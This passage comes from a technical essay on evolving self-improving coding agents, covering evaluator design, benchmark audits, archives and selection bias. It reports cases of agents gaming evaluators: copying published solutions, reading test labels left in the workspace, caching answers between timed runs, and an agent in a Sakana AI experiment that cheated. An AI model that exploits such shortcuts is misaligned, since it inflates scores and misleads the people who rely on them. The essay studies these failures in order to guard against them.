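Shao and colleagues limit the judge in ways that could also be applied to an evaluator. The judge considers one piece of evidence at a time, can read files but not run commands, and must cite the exact lines behind its verdict. An automatic check then rejects any citation to a line or file that does not exist. Where tests are possible, they can set the score while a model only writes the feedback, as Cheng and colleagues' design allows. A misjudgement by the model then wastes a mutation but does not directly promote a bad candidate.

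### How much feedback to return

Feedback should give a model enough detail to find the fault while revealing as little as possible about the answers. The spot-instance evaluator returned the average saving, the mean and spread for each configuration, and features of the traces such as how long cheap machines stayed available. This feedback shows the conditions under which a policy does badly, but gives the model no trace to memorise.

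Returning detailed numbers for each test case is riskier. Shao and colleagues cite an example from the construction of EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, in which the evaluator returned the error on every test case. Over more than 400 submissions, this feedback was enough to reconstruct the hidden targets. An evolutionary search can easily make that many submissions.

The risk of optimising against a fixed score grows with the detail the evaluator returns. The number of tasks passed out of 60 has 61 possible values, so it carries less than 6 bits of information per evaluation. A list of which tasks passed carries up to 60 bits, and a list of decimal errors can carry far more. GEPA's split of its training tasks suggests a reasonable compromise, in which the evaluator returns full logs for one group of tasks and only an average for the group used to select the winning candidate.

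### Limits on time and cost

Zhang and colleagues put a strict time limit on every run in the sandbox, so that an agent stuck in a loop cannot stall the search. The evaluator should also cap the spending per task or report the cost beside the score. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. This technique, called test-time scaling, raises the success rate by using more computation per task. The higher success rate may be worth the money, but if the evaluator ignores cost, these agents can score the same as agents that make better use of each attempt.

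A run that exceeds a limit should normally count as a failure, but a run interrupted by an outage at the model provider should not, because the candidate did not cause the outage. The evaluator has to record which of the two happened and repeat the run after an outage. Otherwise the search can discard a good candidate because of the outage.

### Staged evaluation

Testing every candidate on every task wastes most of the budget on weak candidates, so Zhang and colleagues test agents in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. Agents that can do so attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for 200 in total. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold based on the noise in preliminary runs.

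For $n$ independently drawn tasks and a true success rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which generalises the earlier noise calculation for 60 tasks. The comparison of the three stages below uses $p = 0.5$, where the error is largest. The costs assume the same price per task as Zhang and colleagues' estimate of \$350 for 60 tasks.

| Tasks so far | Agents that reach this stage | Standard error at 50% | Cost so far |
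|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All new agents | 15.8 points | \$58 |
| 60 | Those that can still edit code | 6.5 points | \$350 |
| 200 | Over 40% and in the top two | 3.5 points | \$1,170 |

Ten tasks are enough to detect an agent that has stopped working but far too few to rank working agents, since an agent with a true success rate of 50% will often score 30% or 70%. The version for Polyglot relies more on its first stage, because an agent must solve over 40% of the 10 tasks before it attempts the larger set of 50. If the tasks were independent, an agent with a true rate of 50% would fail this test 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass it 15% of the time. The rule saves money, but it also discards some good agents by chance.

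Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. Comparing candidates on the same tasks is a cheaper way to gain precision. Candidates 7 and 12 in the invented example solved 18 and 21 of 60 tasks, a difference of 5 percentage points. If they had attempted different tasks, the standard error of that difference would be about 8.5 points. Suppose instead that they attempted the same tasks and both solved 14 of them, so that 4 were solved only by the parent and 7 only by the child. The tasks with equal results then cancel out, and the standard error falls to about

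$$\frac{\sqrt{4 + 7}}{60} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 points, which is still more than the difference itself. Choosing the highest of many such scores adds a bias of its own, which the extra 140 tasks only dilute, because the final score still includes the 60 that earned the agent its place.

The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared fourteen ways of choosing a subset on ten agent benchmarks. One method sorts tasks into categories by features such as the repository, the length of the description and whether it includes an error trace, then takes tasks from each category in turn. For one agent on SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks chosen this way gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the result on all 500, and cost \$47 instead of \$225. A random sample of 100 would typically miss by about 4 points, so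 some of that accuracy was probably luck. But the method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks when using a fifth of the tasks.

Asgari and colleagues also had a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest. Of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it chose, 53.0% exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of a random sample. Such a subset is a good source of failure logs for the mutating model but gives a poor estimate of the overall success rate. This is another reason to use separate tasks for feedback and for scores.

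Stages can also differ in realism. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with a rough cost model, then moving to more detailed simulators, and testing only the remaining candidates on the real system. This works only if the earlier stages rank candidates in roughly the same order as the later ones, which can be checked by running a few early candidates through every stage.

### Known-good programs and the SWE-bench Verified audit

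Before the search starts, its designer can test the evaluator by submitting programs whose quality is known. The obvious first choice is the reference solution to each task, which should get full marks. This test catches missing files and broken environments. Shao and colleagues found that one task in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work, had inconsistent settings that could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

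Running the reference solution cannot reveal tests that accept only that solution. Such tests can easily get through a careful review, as SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI created this set of 500 problems in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removing those with faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

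In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, one problem requires changing the diagram tool in pylint, a code checker, so that it reads Python type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the reference solution defines but the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for work that the description did not mention. One problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

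The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the whole set, and the rest could contain more. A representative sample of 60 tasks would therefore include about ten faulty ones. If no candidate can solve those ten, they make up a third of the failures at a 50% success rate and two thirds at 75%. As the agents improve, the mutating model therefore learns increasingly from logs of faulty tasks.

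Faulty tests can also give the wrong harness a higher score. An instruction to fix related bugs nearby would help an agent pass tests that check for more than the task describes, but a maintainer who asked for one small repair might not want the extra changes. Memorisation can also raise the score. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some tasks, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter the tests required, recalled from later releases of the software. A mutation that prompts more such recall would raise the score without improving the agent's debugging.

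A designer can catch many of these faults by asking someone who has not seen the tests to solve a sample of tasks from the descriptions alone. If a careful reviewer considers a solution correct but the evaluator rejects it, the task needs repair or removal. Newer benchmarks need the same check. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

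### Known-bad programs, empty submissions and repeated runs

Running bad programs through the evaluator checks that it doesn't give undeserved credit. A submission should score zero if it is empty, always returns the same constant, or leaves the repository unchanged. Harder cases are also useful, such as a patch that hides a crash by catching every error. If that patch passes, the tests are too weak to guide a search.

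Shao and colleagues found that even an empty submission can earn points. In a task from the benchmark WildClawBench, an agent that was not trying to cheat read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The benchmark's own check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring code did not use that result and gave full marks.

To measure how much such faults matter, Shao and colleagues use the difference

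$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut or fault and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. For the empty summary, $G$ was 1.00. It was at least 0.447 in all five cases where they had a suitable comparison, though these were cases with a known fault and do not show how common large errors are.

Running one unchanged candidate repeatedly shows how noisy the score is and can also show whether anything carries over between runs. Shao and colleagues illustrate the danger of carryover with a constructed benchmark that runs a program three times to warm up and then times it on the same inputs. A program can store its answers during the warm-up and look them up once timing starts, and the lookup took only about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is a normal programming technique, so a reviewer who read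 only the code might see nothing wrong. If the time rises sharply when the inputs change between the warm-up and the measurement, the original score measured the lookup.

The designer should also list every file that a candidate can read while it works. One AutoLab task asks for the smallest neural network that can judge positions in a board game, but its setup puts the test positions and their correct labels in the agent's workspace. A program that returned the stored labels would appear to be a perfect network of size zero. Shao and colleagues found a shortcut in 24 of AutoLab's 36 tasks. In 19 of them, the cause was hidden data that the agent could read or a fault in the scoring procedure. The agent ignored the shortcut and did the work properly in several of these tasks, so 24 is the number of tasks with a shortcut, not the number in which the agent cheated. A search tries many more programs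 than a single agent does and keeps the ones that score highest, so an agent's good behaviour on a task is weak evidence that a search would also avoid the shortcut.

Most repairs for these cases are simple: scoring only valid submissions, generating fresh inputs for each timed run, clearing stored data between runs, and keeping the correct answers on a machine that the candidate cannot reach. Public answers are harder to remove. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, Shao and colleagues judged 331 of 494 passing runs misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. They found no fault in other groups of runs, including 139 runs from the machine-learning benchmark MLS-Bench Lite. They recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, the agents or the scoring code change.

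## Keeping an archive and choosing parents

After the evaluator scores a candidate, the search needs one rule to decide whether to keep it and another to choose which kept candidate to change next. These rules are independent. SICA, for example, keeps its earlier agents but always picks the best one as the parent, so the others are only there for the agent writing the next edit to read.

### Four ways to keep candidates

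The simplest search keeps only the latest candidate. Each mutation starts from the version before it, so a harmful edit persists until another mutation happens to undo it.

Keeping only the best candidate avoids this, because a child replaces its parent only if it scores higher. This method, called hill climbing, stalls at a local optimum and can also stall because of noise in the scores. Suppose an agent that truly solves 30% of tasks has a lucky run and scores 40% on 60 of them. A child that truly solves 35% is better, but if the tasks are independent, it will score above 40% only about one time in six, so the search will probably discard it.

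MAP-Elites, introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), keeps the best candidate of each kind. The user chooses a few features of the candidates and divides each into ranges, which together form a grid. For an agent, the features might be the cost per task and the length of its code. The search draws a candidate from the grid at random, mutates it, and measures the child's features and score. The child enters the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate. In the invented example from earlier, candidates 7 and 12 solved 18 and 21 of 60 tasks. If number 12 costs four times as much per task, the two will probably occupy different cells and both survive. If they share a cell, number 12 replaces number 7 on a lead of three tasks, which may be luck.

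The finished grid also shows what each kind of candidate can achieve, such as how much less accurate cheap agents are than expensive ones. But *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) notes that filling the grid takes a great many evaluations. If scoring an agent costs \$350, as it did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, scoring one agent for each of the 100 cells in a ten-by-ten grid would cost \$35,000. Grids are therefore better suited to solution programs with cheap evaluators.

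The fourth option is to keep every candidate that still works. This makes sense for agents, because their code takes up little space and scoring a candidate may have cost hundreds of dollars. The archive then fills with mediocre candidates, and the results depend heavily on the rule for choosing parents.

### Islands

A search can also divide its candidates into separate populations, called islands, which breed independently and occasionally exchange their best members. In a single population, a candidate with an early lead can produce so many children that nearly all candidates soon descend from it. Islands give other designs time to develop. If islands exchange members too often, they behave like a single population again, and if they do so too rarely, each has to rediscover improvements already found on the others.

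FunSearch and OpenEvolve both use islands. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent runs each island and keeps its own MAP-Elites grid. The islands form a ring. After an island has submitted a fixed number of programs, the system pools the grids of its two neighbours and selects a fraction of the programs with the highest scores. It shows the agent any that are new to it, and the agent decides whether to use them. A shared archive records every failed program, so an agent can see what others have already tried. Peng and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from running their own experiments between submissions, but they kept the islands and grids the same throughout, so their results do not show how much either contributes.

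### Why a weaker candidate may be worth keeping

The usual argument for keeping weak candidates comes from novelty search, a method developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. If robots in a maze are scored by their distance to an exit just behind a wall, the best-scoring ones press up against the wall, but the only route out leads away from the exit at first. A search that always prefers higher scores discards the robots that take that route. Novelty search ignores the score and favours robots that end up somewhere new, so it eventually finds the way out. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate candidates stepping stones.

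The same can happen with a coding agent. Suppose a mutation splits the file tool into two commands, one for viewing and one for replacing text, but leaves the prompt describing the old tool. The score falls because the agent calls commands that no longer exist. A second mutation corrects the prompt, and the agent then does better than it did before either mutation. Hill climbing would have discarded the first mutation because it lowered the score, so the second could not have built on it.

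The argument shows that some weak candidates are necessary, but not which ones. Most weak agents don't lead to better ones, and a search that pursued novelty alone would use most of its budget on them. The argument is probably also weaker for language models than for the random mutations it was first applied to, because a model can change the tool and the prompt in one edit without passing through the bad version. How much of the budget should go to weak candidates therefore has to be settled by experiment.

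### The Darwin Gödel Machine's algorithm

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent that can still edit code, and gives nearly all of them some chance of becoming a parent. In outline, Zhang and colleagues run this procedure:

```
score the starting agent and put it in the archive
repeat for 80 iterations:
    parent = draw an agent from the archive with probability p
    report = the model o1 reads the parent's code and a failed attempt,
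             and describes one improvement in the form of a bug report
    child  = the parent edits a copy of its own code to carry out the report
    score  = evaluate the child in stages
    if the child compiles and can still edit code:
        add the child and its score to the archive
return the archive
```

For an agent $i$ with score $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and $n_i$ children that can still edit code, the probability of selection is

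$$p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1 + n_i}.$$

The factor $s_i$ rises with the agent's score and equals one half at a score of 50%. The factor $h_i$ falls as the agent has more children, which makes frequently used parents less likely to be chosen again. An agent with a perfect score cannot be drawn. The system draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, and works on them in parallel. The same agent can be drawn more than once.

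For example, an archive might hold three agents: one that scores 0.50 and has nine children, one that scores 0.40 and has two, and one that scores 0.20 and has none.

| Score | Children | $s$ | $h$ | $s \times h$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 25% |
| 0.40 | 2 | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 48% |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 27% |

The middle agent is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, and the best agent is only slightly more likely to be chosen than the worst. If the best agent had one more working child, it would be the least likely of the three. If none of them had any children, their probabilities would be 6%, 33% and 61%, from worst to best.

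The constants in the formula suit agents that solve fewer than half of the tasks. In that range, a gain of 10 percentage points multiplies $s$ by up to 2.7. Between scores of 70% and 90%, $s$ rises only from 0.88 to 0.98, so the choice of parent depends almost entirely on the number of children. With a stronger starting agent, the midpoint should be higher. The formula also counts only working children, so an agent whose edits always break its code keeps its full weight no matter how many attempts fail.

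### What eighty iterations produced

On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the smaller set of tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the smaller set was probably not easier, and part of the rise to 38.0% probably came from overfitting or luck.

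Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with one component removed at a time. One version kept only the latest working agent. In another, the starting agent wrote every edit, even as later agents improved at the tasks. A third kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent, as SICA does. The table gives each version's final score on the tasks used in its search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
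|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping only the latest agent gave almost no improvement on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The version that always chose the best agent tests the argument for stepping stones more directly, because it differs from the full system only in how it picks parents. It ended about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench and about 8 points below it on Polyglot.

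These comparisons are based on few runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, which averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the other versions vary as little, gaps of ten points or more from that average are unlikely to be luck, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. On SWE-bench, the ranking comes from a single run of each version.

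The versions also ran for the same number of iterations but on unequal budgets. A SWE-bench run cost about \$10,000 for the version that kept only the latest agent and for the one with a fixed editor, compared with \$22,000 for the full system. Much of the difference is probably because the full system produced more working children, which are each tested on at least sixty tasks, while broken ones are tested on ten. About 41 of its 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 in each of the cheaper runs. Nobody knows what the cheaper versions would have scored with another \$12,000. The version that kept only the latest agent had made so little progress that more money might not have helped, but the one with a fixed editor had reached 39.0%.

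Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the system with academic partners, presents such ancestors as the benefit of an archive, because simple hill climbing might have discarded them. But other routes to an equally good agent may have avoided these drops in score. A single score on 60 tasks also has a standard error of about 6 points, so either agent may have been as good as its parent and scored lower by chance. An archive helps in both cases because it keeps weak agents that lead to better ones, as well as good agents with bad scores.

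### Judging a parent by its descendants

The finding that an agent's score can mispredict its potential for self-improvement comes from *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang et al., 2025). For example, one agent might raise its score through test-time scaling, which gives its descendants little to build on. Another might reorganise its code so that new tools are easy to add, which improves scores only once a descendant adds one. The second agent is the better parent despite its lower score.

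The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues call an agent's long-run value as an ancestor its clade-metaproductivity. HGM estimates this by adding up the tasks that the whole clade has solved, $n_s^C$, and failed, $n_f^C$. As *Mendel Gödel Machine* sets out the rule, HGM then draws a random value for each agent from the distribution

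$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1 + n_s^C),\; \kappa(1 + n_f^C)\big)$$

and mutates the agent with the highest value. The distribution is centred near the clade's success rate and narrows as results accumulate. A clade with few results therefore sometimes gets a high draw and a chance to prove itself, a method called Thompson sampling. A larger $\kappa$ narrows the distributions and makes the search favour the clades that already look best.

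Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children solved 20 and 22. Agent B solved 24, but its two children solved 30 and 33. The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A almost twice as often as B, because both have two children and A has the higher score. In HGM, A's clade has solved 72 of 180 tasks and B's has solved 87. With $\kappa = 1$, B would get the higher draw about 94% of the time.

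HGM also does not test each new agent on a fixed set of tasks before it moves on. At each step it either expands the tree by creating a new agent or runs one more task on an existing agent. It expands when

$$N^{\alpha} \geq |V|,$$

where $N$ is the number of task results so far, $|V|$ is the number of agents in the tree, and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the score in the earlier formula. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a tree of 10 agents needs 47 results before it may grow, and a tree of 20 needs 148. The average number of results per agent therefore increases as the tree grows. To decide which agent gets the next task, HGM draws from the same kind of distribution but counts only each agent's own results. Promising agents are tested more, and an agent that fails its first few tasks costs little.

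This takes much less compute than scoring every agent on 60 tasks, but individual scores become very rough. For its comparison, *Mendel Gödel Machine* uses a run of 200 task results and 24 expansions, an average of eight results per agent. Eight results are little evidence of how good an agent is, which is another reason to pool results across a clade. But pooling also makes a good agent with several bad children look bad until one of its descendants does well.

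Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects their method to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, access to the true clade-metaproductivity is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. HGM only estimates this quantity from a small number of tasks, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate it but does not guarantee that the search will find good agents.

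### Using evidence from other branches

In both searches, the model that writes a mutation is normally given one failure by one agent, even when the archive holds hundreds of other attempts. Two systems from 2026 make more use of those other attempts.

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps HGM's rules for when to expand and which agent to expand, and adds two kinds of mutation. In the first, the agent compares two of its own attempts at different tasks and looks for a recurring fault. In the second, it compares its failed attempt with one that an agent from another lineage made at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to work out what made the difference and adapts the idea to its own code, without taking any code directly from the other agent.

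Comparing two failures should narrow down their cause. If a task needs good file search, editing and testing, a single failure could come from any of these. If the agent also fails a task that needs only editing and testing, and both failures have the same cause, file search can be ruled out. *Mendel Gödel Machine* proves that such comparisons help in a simplified model, assuming the evidence is sound. Its simulations vary how much more likely a comparison is than a single failure to lead to a successful repair, and the advantage disappears when the two are equally likely to do so. The simulations show how much a better diagnosis would help, but testing whether language models diagnose better from two logs than from one requires real agents.

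In the real test, HGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine each had 200 evaluations and 24 expansions, using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on subsets of about 60 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| HGM | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Without comparisons between tasks | – | 79.7% |
| Without comparisons between lineages | – | 74.6% |

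The lead over HGM on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks, well within the noise. The lead on Polyglot is about nine tasks and harder to attribute to noise. But removing either kind of comparison brings the Polyglot score back to about HGM's level, and the version without comparisons between lineages finished below HGM. Either the two help only in combination, or scores can vary by ten points or more between searches. *Mendel Gödel Machine* acknowledges that cost limited the number of independent runs, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

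*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) goes further by evolving agents in groups. Its system, GEA, selects two parents at a time and gives both a shared record containing each parent's past code changes and one of its failed attempts, with the logs. Each parent then writes one child, so a tool invented in one branch can reach the other in a single step.

To choose parents, GEA ranks agents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. It represents each agent as a list of ones and zeros for the tasks it solved and failed. The distance between two agents is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and an agent's novelty is its average distance to the four most similar agents. If candidates 7 and 12 solved 14 tasks in common, the distance between them would be

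$$1 - \frac{14}{\sqrt{18 \times 21}} \approx 0.28.$$

This measure has some of the same effect as the child count in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a parent with several similar children has close neighbours and so loses novelty. But it also rewards inconsistency. An agent that solves a different set of tasks on each run can look novel without having any new ability.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each search created the same number of agents at about the same cost, roughly \$13,000 per run on SWE-bench. GEA reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. Both searches switched to a stronger model for the last part of the run, so the comparison is still fair, but some of GEA's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% must come from the model rather than the harness.

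The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks but is impossible on the full 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but is impossible on 60. The 14-point gap is still large for a sample of 60, but its exact size is uncertain.

The histories of the two runs give a more specific reason to think that sharing helps. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool changes that drove improvement. GEA's best agent had eight of them, and the other search's best agent had five. The missing four appeared in the second search, but in branches that its best agent did not descend from. When lineages are kept separate, an archive can contain every part of a better agent without ever combining them. Weng and colleagues also point out that GEA's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents and the other on 9, but this is weaker evidence, since a method that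 combines two parents at every step will produce more ancestors whether or not they contribute anything.

### What an archive costs

Evaluation uses the most compute, because every agent in the archive needs a score. Weak parents also take draws that could have gone to strong ones. Each weak agent is unlikely to be drawn, but there are usually many of them, and their weights add up. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, ten childless agents with scores of 20% have almost the same combined weight as one childless agent with 50%. HGM reduces the compute spent on evaluation by running fewer tasks on weak agents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it, adds a reviewer agent that gives an early signal before the full Polyglot evaluation, and evolves the reviewer along with the coder. This could save many full evaluations, but the reviewer's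 mistakes could then misdirect the search.

The code takes up almost no storage space. GEA's best SWE-bench agent added 9,663 lines, which is well under a megabyte. Logs take more space, and a method that compares old attempts has to keep all their logs. A bigger problem than storage is the number of tokens a model must read to use the archive. Peng and colleagues limit this by showing their agents a one-line summary of each leading program and letting them request the full code of any archived program.

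An archive also preserves scores that were inflated by luck. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that does not reach the final stage of testing keeps the score from its first 60 tasks or fewer. If candidates 7 and 12 are equally good and have the same number of children, number 12's three extra passes make it about 1.5 times as likely to become a parent. The penalty for children reduces this effect, because an agent's selection weight falls to half its initial value after one working child and to a third after two. Without such a penalty, a search that always picks the highest-scoring agent keeps choosing a lucky one until another agent beats its score.

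HGM handles luck better because children do not inherit it. A lucky agent's descendants will tend to score at their true level and pull the clade's average down. But descendants do inherit evaluator exploits, which can make a whole clade look productive. Sharing between branches makes this worse, since an agent that failed honestly can be modelled on one that cheated. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that retained changes in general may encode mistaken lessons as easily as useful ones.

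An archive that records parents and code changes at least lets researchers trace a false score to the edit that caused it, as Sakana AI did when one agent cheated in a side experiment on tool use. Deleting only the agent that cheated is not enough, because its descendants may carry the same edit. In a system like GEA, agents in other lineages that read its record may carry it too.

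## How much picking the best of many inflates a score

A search can report a large gain even if no candidate is better than the starting program and none has exploited the evaluator. Noise in the scores is enough. Write candidate $k$'s measured score as

$$X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the share of tasks it would solve in the long run, over all the work it is meant for, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the error from testing it briefly on a small sample. For a candidate chosen in advance, the error averages zero. For the candidate with the highest score it does not, because a candidate can reach the top through high quality or through a favourable error, and the winner usually has some of both.

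### Eighty equal candidates

Suppose a search produces 80 candidates, all of which truly solve 50% of tasks, and the evaluator scores each one once on its own random 60 tasks. By the standard-error formula used earlier, each score has an error of about 6.5 points. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

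$$50\% + 2.43 \times 6.5 \approx 66\%.$$

The best of the 80 candidates passes about 39 of its 60 tasks but would pass only about 30 of the next 60. A plot of the best score so far would still look like steady progress, rising from about 57% after four candidates to 61% after 16 and 66% after 80. Luck would raise the best score slowly after that, to about 71% after 1,000 candidates. If each candidate were tested on 240 tasks instead of 60, the best of the 80 would score about 58%.

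Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. This shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart, so eighty equal candidates are an unfavourable case. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures but upheld this relationship.

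Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show how to divide a winner's lead into quality and luck. If true quality varies among the candidates with standard deviation $s$, and their separate errors have standard deviation $e$, then under a normal model the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

If the 80 candidates had true success rates spread around 50% with $s = 5$ points, the best scorer would get about 70% on the test, but its true success rate would be about 57%. It would be better than the average candidate, but nearly two thirds of its 20-point lead would be luck. Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, for tasks such as sorting bank customers' queries. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the best rewrite's measured lead was real,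 depending on the model and task.

Luck also affects a search that tests one child at a time and keeps it only if it beats its parent. If a mutation lowers the true success rate by 5.5 points, and the comparison has the 5.5-point standard error from the earlier example of paired tasks, the child will still beat its parent about one time in six. When it does, its measured gain will average about 3 points, so the log will show an improvement even though the agent got worse. Harmful mutations were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version before them.

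### When all candidates face the same tasks

Most searches give every candidate the same tasks, which reduces how much picking the best inflates the score. Suppose every candidate always solves a third of all tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest half the time. A single score on 60 random tasks still has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The choice of tasks contributes about 5.3 points and run-to-run luck about 3.7 (their squares add up to the square of the total). If all 80 candidates face the same 60 tasks, an easy sample raises every score together, so only run-to-run luck can put one candidate ahead of another. With 20 tasks of each kind, the best of 80 equal candidates would score about 59%, instead of the 66% expected if each candidate had its own random sample.

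Run-to-run noise can be smaller than this. In *HARNESS EVOLUTION HITS A CEILING*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for travel-planning agents on 48 tasks that give partial credit, and measured a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs of the same agent. They prove that luck adds at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ to the best of $K$ scores on average. This holds if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, even if they are not independent. Their searches tried 10 to about 30 candidates each, so the limit was 5 to 6 points with one run per candidate and 2.5 to 3 points with four runs averaged. They treat differences below 3.5 points as noise, a threshold that luck alone could have exceeded with single runs.

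Some of the error from the choice of tasks is specific to each candidate. A candidate that happens to suit these 60 tasks will score above its true level every time it runs on them. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, and its rivals shared the rest. Unlike luck, a good fit to the search set can also be inherited by children, so mutations that add to the fit survive and accumulate over many generations.

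Hu and Tang followed such loops for up to 20 generations, using the same search items throughout, and scored the results on 600 held-out items. In a study planned in writing before the first run, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 search items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They also examined GEPA, the prompt search described earlier. With 16 validation items, its reported gain on the bank queries was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

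A larger set made the scores GEPA reported more accurate but did not detectably improve the prompts it returned. Scoring each candidate on only 16 items lets the same budget cover far more candidates, which may have made up for the poorer choices between them. These experiments evolved short instructions, not agents with tools, whose scores usually vary more between runs.

### Three kinds of inflation and Goodhart's law

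A score can therefore be too high because of lucky selection or because the candidates have adapted to a reused search set. It can also mislead because the measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values. Further tests can separate these effects. The table shows how an inflated candidate is expected to compare with the starting program when tested again.

| Cause of the inflated gain | Same tasks, new runs | Fresh tasks, same scoring | Measure closer to the goal |
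|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky selection | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Adaptation to the search set | Holds | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Measure fails at extreme values | Holds | Holds | Shrinks or reverses |

All three are cases of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, lists four mechanisms behind the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified.

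Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with a goal, so the highest scorers are on average worse than their scores suggest. In the simplest case, a candidate wins by luck, as when candidate 12 beats an equally able candidate 7 by three lucky passes. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayesian statistics shows how far to discount a high score.

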